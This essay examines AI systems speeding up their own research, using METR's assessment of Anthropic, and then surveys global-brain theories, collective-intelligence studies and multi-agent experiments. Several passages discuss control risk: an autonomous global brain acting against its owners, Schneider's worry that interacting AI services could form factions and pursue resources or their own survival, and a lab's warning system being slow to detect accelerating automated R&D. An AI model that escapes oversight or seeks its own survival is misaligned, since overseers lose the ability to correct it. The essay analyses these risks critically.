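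The same data hint that the pace was still rising. In Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, the estimated speed-up was 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included newer, unreleased models, so those models probably lie above the trend line through the older ones. But the difference is well within the margin of error.

There is less evidence on the interval between generations. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. Intervals of about a month would be much shorter than the six months assumed in the earlier examples. However, a company with enough chips can train several models at once, so the dates don't show that each model helped to build the next. The generation time in Ord's sense could be much longer than the gap between finished training runs.

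#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question of cause.

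Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have gained from appearing to move quickly. But its public claims erred toward understating its speed. In August it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version of the same report, it called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. It said publicly that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

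### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a laboratory held its staff, computing power and other outside inputs fixed. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it corresponds to a returns exponent above 1. Their test multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

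returns to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms

The returns to research are the ratio λ/β from the growth models. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The estimated gain in capability is about 6.5, so making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch index. The loop then sustains itself if the remaining quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

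If researchers make their algorithms 10 per cent more efficient, the next model scores about 0.6 points higher. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, effort rises by about a tenth, which is just enough to offset the extra difficulty of finding the next improvement. If each point adds less, growth slows unless the company adds people or chips.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave almost no benefit at the start and a fourfold gain at the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Since the fourfold figure is probably too high, the true average is probably lower still.

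The threshold is less certain than this comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using that estimate doubles the first quantity and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster since laboratories began running coding agents on a large scale, and counting that growth would raise the threshold again. The calculation identifies which quantities matter, but it can't yet establish whether the industry is above the threshold.

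The gain per point is probably rising too. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the productivity with the newest internal model that they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A gain of 15 per cent per point doubles productivity in five points, so the reports, taken at face value, would pass the test if the newer model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5. But they come from an informal poll, which METR considers very weak evidence, and few people would base a claim of self-sustaining acceleration on them. A controlled experiment that gave similar teams models of different ability would be far more convincing.

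Even if the loop passed the test, it might not pass it for long. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some parts of the process. For example, if a program uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, better code can at most double its speed. Or AI may improve only one of two necessary stages of training, and the other then becomes the bottleneck. The loop might also improve AI at narrow, easily checked tasks such as coding and mathematics without much effect on the broader abilities that matter to the economy. Each case would fit the weak version much better than the strong one.

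Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, METR researchers who co-wrote the paper, said in an informal note that they did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). METR's assessment at Anthropic similarly found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and was not confident in this conclusion.

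### Which version the record fits

The record up to early November 2026 fits the beginning of the weak version better than it fits no feedback or a strong explosion. One leading laboratory was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason. The evidence for this comes from one company, and outsiders can't inspect most of it. A doubling is also much smaller than the speedup in the earlier example, where ten years of progress happened in one year.

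It is less clear whether this burst is already large enough to matter for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, the company's warning system was slow to detect a fairly small burst, which is the kind of failure that makes the weak version worrying.

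The strong version remains open. METR's main figure compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it, which can't show whether the pace rose once or keeps rising. The growth models' curves also differ by much less than METR's margin of error for the first year or two.

Forecasts don't settle the question either. In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

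The most informative evidence would be measurements like METR's, repeated every few months at several laboratories and reported with the growth of staff and computing power. If the pace of progress rose from two to four to eight times the old rate while those inputs grew no faster than before, the strong version would become much more likely, especially if the gains extended to tasks that are hard to check. If the pace stayed near twice the old rate while AI took over more and more of the research, the natural explanation would be diminishing returns or a bottleneck, and only the weak version would have support. If the pace fell back towards the old rate once the figures included every developer's models, even the weak version would be in doubt.

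## What a global brain would be

METR and Epoch AI measure individual models, but Vinge also thought that a large computer network and its users might together become superhumanly intelligent. Such a worldwide network of people and machines, regarded as one information-processing system, is called a global brain. The idea is older than computer networks, and for decades its advocates did not explain how the network would think.

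### From an encyclopaedia to a brain

In *World Brain*, a collection of essays and addresses, the English novelist H. G. Wells (1938) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone on Earth could consult. He called it a "planetary memory" and hoped that shared knowledge would bring world peace. The encyclopaedia would have been only the memory of a global brain, since its readers would still have done all the thinking.

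Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, coined the term "global brain" in 1982. According to Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), Russell compared world society to an organism and hoped that practices such as meditation would bring people closer together. He and the complexity researcher Gottfried Mayer-Kress also argued that complex systems tend to reach a new level of organisation once they have enough parts, and that the world would soon have almost as many people as the 10 billion neurons then thought to be in the brain. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy. Later estimates put the brain at about 100 billion neurons, and the number of parts cannot explain what they do together.

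Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, complained in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that none of the proposals he had read made clear how the network would learn, think, solve problems or discover new concepts. He and his colleague Johan Bollen tried to supply the missing mechanism.

### Links that strengthen with use

In the brain, connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together, a principle known as Hebb's rule. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, proposed that links between web pages should do the same. At the time, only people could add links, and no individual could survey millions of documents. A web that recorded which links its visitors followed could reorganise itself by three rules:

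- **Frequency:** When a visitor goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1 point.
- **Transitivity:** If the visitor continues from B to C, a link from A to C gains 0.5 points, even if no page has shown that link before.
- **Symmetry:** The link from B back to A gains 0.3 points.

Suppose a visitor goes from "dog" to "cat" to "mouse". The links from dog to cat and from cat to mouse gain a point each, the possible shortcut from dog to mouse gains half a point, and the two return links gain 0.3 points each. Each page shows only its ten strongest links. New links can therefore appear through transitivity (the shortcut) and symmetry (the return links), and the ones people use frequently remain.

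Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, tested these rules on a network of 150 common English nouns that started with random links. About 1,200 volunteers took part in two experiments. Each saw a word, chose the best association from a list of ten, moved to that word and chose again. At first, "mind" was linked to words such as "table", "order" and "party". After 4,200 choices across the network, the strongest links from "mind" were to "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view".

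The two experiments used different volunteers and different random starting links, yet the groups of related words that emerged overlapped by 76 per cent. In the first experiment, which had no symmetry rule, almost every path ended in the same cluster of popular words, so volunteers rarely visited words outside it and the network learned little about them. The symmetry rule reduced this problem in the second experiment by creating links that led back out of the cluster.

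The result shows that a crowd can build a shared memory without anyone organising it. But the network learned only associations that its users already had, and it solved no problem that they could not. Bollen and Heylighen noted that neural networks normally act, observe the effect and correct their knowledge, whereas the Web "evolves, but does not adapt". Learning from visitors' choices made the network adapt to its users, but gave it no way to discover that a popular link was wrong.

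Heylighen and Bollen based the global brain's thinking on spreading activation, in which an active concept activates the concepts linked to it. Their example is a dog owner who wants to know why the dog keeps licking a mirror. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" may find nothing, but activation can spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass". If each search word starts with an activation of 1 and every link passes on half, a document linked to all three broader terms receives 0.75, and a document linked to only one receives 0.25. The right document can therefore rank first even though it contains none of the owner's words.

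Small programs called agents would play the role of thoughts, carrying these searches from computer to computer. People would also be part of the system. If the Web detected a gap in its information, it would send a question to the person most likely to know the answer.

Heylighen and Bollen left open whether people would accept this role and whether the network could reconcile their conflicting goals. People lose little by sharing knowledge, since they still have it afterward, but people who know the same facts can still want opposite things. A network could therefore store knowledge well and search it quickly even if its members never agreed on what to do.

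### An argument in four premises

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, revived the idea for the age of chatbots. The Global Brain Argument of Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, which she completed in January 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. **Hyperintelligence:** AI keeps getting smarter until there are one or more "hyperintelligent" systems.
2. **Global brain:** At least one of them is a complex adaptive system with an integrated, worldwide presence on the internet, and it includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
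3. **Nodes:** People connect to this system as two-way nodes.
4. **Membership:** If the first three premises hold, these people become part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that people who connect in this way become part of a global brain.

"Hyperintelligent" covers both superintelligence and what Schneider calls savant systems. A savant system can handle many kinds of task and far exceeds people at some, but it has serious deficits at others. An example is a chatbot that writes ten pages in seconds but invents half of its references. A system can therefore be hyperintelligent without matching people at every task, and Schneider thinks that anyone who waits for AI to become humanlike may overlook a powerful system that never does.

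A complex adaptive system, such as an economy, consists of connected parts that learn from experience. The parts organise themselves without complete central control, and the system responds to changes inside and outside it. Its behaviour is often weakly emergent, meaning it arises from the parts but is unexpected given the principles that govern them. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards.

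A node is anything that supplies input to the system or computes something for it. A camera that only sends pictures of a beach is a one-way node. A two-way node, or "D-node", also receives feedback and responds to it. Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it, and autonomous if it sets its own goals and acts on them, perhaps against its owners' wishes.

Under her working definition, a global brain must also draw on a large amount of internet content and have many of the abilities of a human brain, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition. It need not be conscious, and she does not claim that the whole internet forms one mind.

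### How much the definition lets in

The first premise is easy to accept because so little is needed to make it true. Schneider accepted it because the chatbots of 2024 were already faster and better read than any person. But by that standard, a system can be "hyperintelligent" and still be worse than people at many things, so the premise gives no reason to think that a global brain would be more intelligent overall than its users.

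Most of the uncertainty is in the second premise, and Schneider is unsure whether it is already true. Governments may run what she calls shadow megasystems, which combine data from public services with secret sensors and computers. Outsiders can't tell how intelligent these systems are or how closely their parts work together. If the premise is not yet true, she expects it to become true within five to ten years, by about 2035 at the latest. This secrecy is a sensible reason for doubt, but it also means that no public evidence could show the premise to be false today.

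Some of her conditions exclude very little. Weak emergence is common, and almost anything with an owner is either autonomous or under an organisation's control. A search engine that only matches keywords fails the definition because it lacks general intelligence. If its owner adds a language model that can answer questions on any subject, it might meet every condition, even though a search engine with a chatbot is less than the term "global brain" suggests.

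The world economy adapts and often surprises economists, but it is not an artificial system, nobody controls it, and it has no goals of its own. Yet many of its firms use AI with most of the abilities on Schneider's list. To exclude the economy, the definition has to require that the system as a whole have those abilities, with its parts sharing what they learn. By the same standard, a technology company whose photo app recognises faces and whose translation app understands Portuguese has one intelligent system only if the two apps work together. Schneider mentions measures of integration but does not apply one.

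Other definitions are much broader. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) treats society as a single network of people, companies, cities and machines, and traces the growth of its intelligence back about 2.5 million years to the first toolmakers. By that standard, a global brain of some kind has existed since long before the internet, so predicting that one is about to appear would be uninformative. Schneider's definition requires AI, so she at least makes a claim that could turn out false.

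#### Users and parts

Social media is Schneider's main evidence for the third premise. An algorithm uses people's reactions to choose what to show them next, and what it shows them changes their reactions. This feedback is real, but it isn't enough to make a user part of the system. A driver and a car also affect each other constantly, and few people would call the driver a component of the car.

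Under her definition, a node has to do something for the system, which is a better test. Someone who reads a stored map on a phone is only a user. If the phone reports its speed to a navigation app, the app can send other drivers down a different road, and their speeds then change the advice the first driver receives, so that driver is both a user and a part of the system. Losing one driver would barely affect the app, just as losing one neuron barely affects a brain, but without any drivers the app would have no traffic data.

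Whether the fourth premise adds anything depends on what "node" means. If a node is a component of the system, people who are nodes are already part of it, so the premise is trivial. If a node is merely someone who exchanges information with the system, the premise is the most controversial step in the argument, and Schneider offers little support for it. The navigation example suggests that membership comes in degrees.

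Being part of a network also doesn't by itself make the network part of a person's mind. Schneider suspects that using a laptop isn't enough to do this, but that a brain implant that works closely with the surrounding tissue could be.

#### Where one network ends

Online networks overlap, unlike brains, which are enclosed in separate skulls. One app may supply data to several networks that use it for different purposes, and some of the networks' members may be hidden. Schneider calls this the network identification problem. She concludes that people may be unable to find out how many global brains they belong to, let alone how those systems use people's data.

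A system can be real even if its boundary is blurred. Ecologists can study a lake without deciding whether every visiting duck is part of it. But a blurred boundary does make the second premise harder to test, since a network may look well or badly integrated depending on which services are included. One remedy is to set the boundary separately for each question. If the question is why a woman saw a certain advertisement, the relevant network contains the services whose data affected which advertisement she saw.

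### Four cases

The following table applies Schneider's working definition to four systems. The judgements follow from her stated conditions, but she did not make these comparisons herself.

| Condition | Internet of 2000 | Stock market | Wikipedia with its editors | One company's linked AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperintelligent artificial system | No | No | No | Yes, as a savant system |
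| Complex adaptive system | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Draws on much internet content | Yes | Only through its traders | Yes | Yes |
| Many of a brain's abilities | No, mainly memory | No, mainly prediction | No, mainly memory | Yes, across its services |
| Includes nodes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous or under an organisation's control | Neither | Neither | Unclear | Under control |

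The internet of 2000 clearly does not meet the definition of a global brain. It had plenty of content and users, but the thinking came mostly from the users rather than the system.

A stock market comes closer in one respect. Its prices combine the knowledge of many traders, who are two-way nodes because they respond to prices and change them by trading. The exchange sets the rules of trading but doesn't choose the prices. If AI programs from hundreds of firms made most of the trades, the market would contain more artificial intelligence, but those programs would still compete for their owners' profits, and the market would have no goal of its own.

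Wikipedia is the closest thing to what Wells wanted. By 2010 its English version had over 3 million articles, and Heylighen thought it was approaching Wells's world memory but was "still far from" an active, autonomous global brain. An editor is a two-way node, since other editors correct her changes and she responds to their corrections. Someone who only reads the articles contributes almost nothing. The broader definition at the start of this section includes Wikipedia, but Schneider's excludes it mainly because its intelligence belongs to people. That makes her definition a poor guide to whether people can become more intelligent together, which researchers can study by measuring how groups perform.

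Linked AI services best fit the idea of a global brain. Schneider's example is Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose search, email, documents, maps and translation share resources and respond to one another's data. She puts Google's share of search activity at about 92 per cent. She imagines that these services could become an "Alphabet Global Brain" if they grow more intelligent and integrated.

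A complex adaptive system is supposed to organise itself, at least in part, but a company would control this one and plan how its products fit together. Schneider allows for central hubs, but tighter planning would still make the services less like a complex adaptive system, while looser planning would weaken the company's control. The best candidate is also far from the network Heylighen described, which no individual, organisation or machine controls.

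### The people behind the content

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier rejects the idea that intelligence is emerging from the internet. In Communications of the ACM, he argues that people who believe this overlook the millions who upload the text, pictures, links and votes, often anonymously and without pay. If people credit the result to a global brain, they see no reason to pay those who contributed to it. He points to recording musicians and investigative journalists, who already found it harder to earn a living than before the internet became popular. He prefers a 1960s plan by Ted Nelson, a pioneer of linked documents, in which every reader would pay the author a tiny amount.

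This is a strong objection to the way people talk about a global brain, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. A brain made partly of people would get much of its intelligence from them, just as the word associations in Bollen and Heylighen's experiment came from the volunteers. Heylighen and Bollen themselves suggested small automatic payments for knowledge.

Lanier's more troublesome point is that a network might seem intelligent only because its users have lowered their standards. People adapt to machines and sometimes make themselves stupider so that an algorithm will look smart, as he thinks Americans did when they relied on deeply flawed algorithms for credit and mortgages. He concludes that we will never know whether the network has become smarter or its users have lowered their standards. That is too pessimistic, because researchers can set problems whose answers they can check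 independently, and then compare the network's results with those of its members working alone.

### Strange intelligence

Even a fair comparison may not produce a single winner. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) build on Schneider's account of savant systems and argue that AI and humans can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Possible goals and environments are countless, and nobody has a neutral way to weight them.

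Suppose a network scores 100 for recalling facts and 30 for planning, while a person scores 60 for both. If the two abilities count equally, the network averages 65 and the person 60. If planning counts twice as much as recall, the network's average falls to about 53 and the person's stays at 60. Neither weighting is the correct one, so asking which is more intelligent makes little sense without specifying the ability.

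Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. An image classifier, for example, may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare such blind spots with the optical illusions that fool humans, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Bizarre mistakes and high IQ test scores are therefore both weak evidence about a system's wider abilities. A global brain would probably be stranger still, since it could answer obscure questions in seconds but be unable to settle on a plan.

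Their argument also affects the singularity hypothesis. They point out that a graph of exponential growth in intelligence needs a scale of intelligence on its vertical axis. If no such scale exists, claims that machines will be a thousand times as intelligent as people look doubtful. But some comparisons don't need one. A system that beats people at every task is ahead of them however the tasks are weighted, and the self-improvement loop depends on how well AI does AI research, which is a much narrower ability than intelligence. Chalmers's version of the singularity argument, which replaces "intelligence" with any ability that can improve itself, is also unaffected.

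Chilson and Schwitzgebel think lopsided systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that surpasses people at virtually everything. Current differences between AI and brains support this view, but they don't show that AI's remaining weaknesses will be permanent.

### A system that nobody designed

A lopsided system can still be dangerous, especially if it has no single maker. The usual control problem in AI safety concerns one superintelligent system that outwits the people in charge of it. Schneider describes another, the AI megasystem control problem, an idea she developed with Kyle Kilian. Rival companies and governments build AI services separately and make each one safe in isolation. The services then interact on the internet, where their combined behaviour may be something none of their makers expected. She compares a company that studies only its own chatbot to someone who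 tries to explain a flock by watching one bird.

Suppose one company's program summarises the news, another's trades shares based on the summaries, and a third's writes market reports. A false rumour about a bank appears online. The first program includes it in a summary, the second sells the bank's shares, and the third cites the rumour to explain the fall in price. The first program then treats that report as confirmation, and the second sells more shares. Each program has done its job, but together they form a loop that damages the bank and that no company owns.

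None of the three programs in this example has the goal of harming the bank, and together they have no goal at all. Schneider also fears that AI services could form alliances and factions, merge into larger systems and begin to pursue resources or their own survival. Part of her evidence is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned to stockpile objects in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The players found strategies that nobody had taught them, but the game gave each team its goal from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that separately built services would develop a common goal. Her worry about unplanned interactions is therefore much better supported than her worry about a new agent with its own goals.

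Human control would not remove the danger, because a government could use a system it controls to watch its population or spread false information. Nobody controls a system that spans several companies. The companies could test their services together before releasing them, but competitors have commercial reasons to keep their systems private. They also may not know which services to include, because of the network identification problem.

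## How groups and networks perform against single minds

Researchers can measure how well a network solves problems without deciding whether it counts as a global brain under Schneider's definition. The result depends on what they compare the network with. A team may beat its average member but lose to its best one, or beat all its members but lose to an outside expert. Effort also matters, so if ten people spend a day on a problem, it may be fairer to compare them with one person who spends ten days on it.

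Groups can do better than a single mind mainly by pooling several judgements on the same question, so that individual errors cancel out, or by dividing the work among their members.

### Pooling judgements

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, applies to majority votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

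Suppose three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 voters the figure is 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. About forty such voters do as well as one expert who is right 90 per cent of the time.

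The theorem also implies that a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong on a question that misleads most people. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because people read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity, and *c* is the correlation between any two people's errors. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

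*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10. Another thousand people would raise it only from 9.91 to 9.96, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. As the crowd grows, the result approaches 1/*c*, so halving the correlation doubles the limit.

The formula is only a rough guide for votes, because the outcome also depends on how voters come to share their errors. Suppose 1,000 voters are again each right 60 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.1. If common sources push everyone slightly in the same direction on every question, the majority is right only about three-quarters of the time, roughly as often as a majority of ten independent voters. But if all the voters copy one source on a tenth of the questions and think for themselves on the rest, the correlation is still 0.1 and the majority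 is right 96 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Copies of one model were trained the same way, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, and a thousand of them may add little to a vote. This supports the critic who expected a company staffed only by copies of one researcher to share all her blind spots. Shared mistakes matter less when the copies divide up the work, because they are then not all voting on the same question.

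### Whether groups have a general intelligence

The jury theorem doesn't cover groups that talk, argue and plan together. To measure such groups, psychologists borrowed a method from IQ testing. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and a statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence, summarises this pattern. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups, which they called *c* (not the correlation *c* above).

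Two studies tested 699 people in total. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores in the first study and 44 per cent in the second, which is typical of individual intelligence tests. In the first study, the correlation between a group's *c* score and its result at checkers was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between its members' average intelligence and that result was only 0.18, which could easily be chance. In the second study, the correlation between *c* and the final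 task was weaker, at 0.28.

Groups scored higher on *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and spoke more equally in conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the emotion test. Members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with *c* (0.15), and group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it.

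Even if *c* is real, it only ranks groups against other groups. It can't show that groups are more intelligent than individuals, just as a range of IQ scores among people can't show whether people are cleverer than chimpanzees. Woolley and colleagues had 63 people do the design task alone, but they used the results to show that intelligence predicts individual performance, not to compare individuals with groups.

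#### The dispute over the factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six earlier samples and concluded that the *c* factor explains little of the variation on many group tasks. They also suspected that low-effort groups had inflated the factor. A group that doesn't care will score badly on everything, so including such groups makes scores on different tasks correlate even if there is no general ability behind them.

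Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, accepted that some groups do better across different tasks but attributed this to their members' intelligence. In their experiments, individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences in group IQ. The later study *High-performing teams* found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, reading emotions or the share of women. It did find a moderate link with conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and hardworking.

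*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) is the most useful summary. Across eight samples totalling 857 groups, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on other tasks, half the correlation Woolley and colleagues found for checkers. Members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance in the five samples that measured it, but three older reviews of group performance put that correlation at 0.28, slightly above the figure for *c*. About 80 per cent of the studies Rowe and colleagues examined were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Woolley or her associates reproduced the factor in every attempt they made, while all independent attempts failed at least in part.

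A larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for *c*. How a group worked together predicted its score best, followed by the skill of its members. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the first was about twice as important as the second. Because Woolley was one of the researchers, the analysis doesn't settle the doubts about independent replication. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) has since analysed a dataset of the same size and found that a model with three narrower abilities (collective memory, attention and reasoning) fit the data better than the alternatives tested.

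The evidence suggests that able members and a good way of working together both help a group, but nobody has established how much each contributes. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, the collective intelligence factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variation among groups that met in person and 41 per cent among groups that communicated only by text, which is encouraging for networks. But each group had only four members, so the result may not hold for a million people who share a website.

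### A chess game and a proof

Two internet experiments tested much larger groups on difficult problems. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began a game against anyone who wanted to join the opposing side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to vote on each move and played the one with the most votes. Four strong young players published recommendations, and the voters discussed them on an online forum.

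Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he said he had never put so much effort into a game. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly playing alone. Much of their strength came from Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old American and one of the four advisers. She analysed positions with people on the forum, and the voters followed her advice for much of the game. Near the end, one of her recommendations did not reach the official site in time, the voters chose a different move, and Kasparov won soon afterwards.

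The World therefore played far better than its average member and probably better than its best member, but it lost to one exceptional individual. One game isn't enough to tell how often he would have won.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers started the Polymath project in early 2009 by asking readers of his blog to work together on a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem concerns a generalised form of noughts and crosses. It states that any fixed fraction of the board's cells, however small, must contain a complete line if the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had proved it in 1991 using advanced methods.

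Gowers and Michael Nielsen described the result in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (2009). In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments and found the core of a new proof. The participants included Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so this was not an ordinary crowd. Either might have found a proof alone, but probably not in five weeks of spare time.

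#### Why one crowd lost and the other succeeded

Kasparov's opponents had one vote each, so a player who saw the best move still needed thousands of others to choose it. When the best move is hard to find, most amateurs will be wrong, and under the jury theorem a larger group is then more likely to choose wrongly. In the Polymath project, by contrast, one person's good idea was enough, because the others could check the reasoning. Chess players can check a short sequence of moves in the same way, but they often can't prove that a quiet move will turn out well thirty moves later.

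A proof is also easier to divide into parts than a game. One person can work on a special case while another looks for a counterexample, and a failed attempt does little harm. In chess, each move has to fit the plan behind the previous ones, and players can't take back a bad move. If a slight majority favours attack on one turn and defence on the next, the group may do worse than if it had followed either plan throughout.

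The size of the crowd mattered less. A few dozen experts who could test one another's ideas achieved more than tens of thousands of voters did, although the voters also faced an opponent.

Even in mathematics, groups seem to be better at some stages of the work than at others. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath project then reduced this bound to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, found a new method that brought it down to 600, and the group used his method to reach 246. Individuals supplied the new methods, and the group was good at improving them. This is only one example, but it suggests that a network may speed up research without replacing the individuals who find new methods.

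### Networks of AI agents

People in a group differ in ability and motivation, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of working together. AI agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps) allow a cleaner test, because researchers can give one agent and a team the same model, tools and budget.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 such configurations on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

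- Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their results without a vote.
- Centralised agents reported to a coordinator.
- Decentralised agents debated with one another.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and also let agents talk directly.

Every team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member of a team could take fewer steps.

| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team |
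|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 57% to 81% better |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% worse to 9% better |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 11% worse to 6% better |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34% | 19% worse to 2% better |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 2% to 15% worse |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 57% | 39% to 70% worse |

The last column shows the percentage change from the single agent's score. In financial analysis, for example, centralised teams raised the score from 35 to 63 per cent, an 81 per cent improvement. Averaged across all the tasks and kinds of team, adding agents made almost no difference (a loss of 0.3 per cent).

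The financial tasks are easy to divide. One agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third studies the firm's operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these jobs one at a time and may run out of steps before it has looked widely enough.

In the planning game, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The second agent's work was unnecessary because every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages about the job.

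Communication becomes a bigger burden as a team grows. Four agents can form six pairs, but a hundred can form 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency does not rise in proportion to the number of agents, and that more structured coordination can limit this burden. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

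Independent teams did worst on five of the six sets of tasks. Their members don't confer, like the jurors in Condorcet's theorem, but they have no vote to cancel out errors. By one measure, mistakes caused 17 times as much extra work in independent teams as with a single agent, compared with 4.4 times in centralised teams, where the coordinator could catch some mistakes. Final results differed much less. By a second measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

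Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds at about 45 per cent of tasks. But decentralised teams still gained 6 per cent on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 63 per cent. Better models would pass the 45 per cent threshold on more kinds of task, though companies would probably also give them harder tasks, where a team may help again.

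The experiment has limits that favour the single agent. The teams had at most four agents, though a laboratory can run thousands, and a company in a hurry may accept a larger total budget if a team finishes sooner. The software and terminal tests used only 20 problems each, so small differences on those may be due to chance. The contrast between financial analysis and planning is too large for chance to explain.

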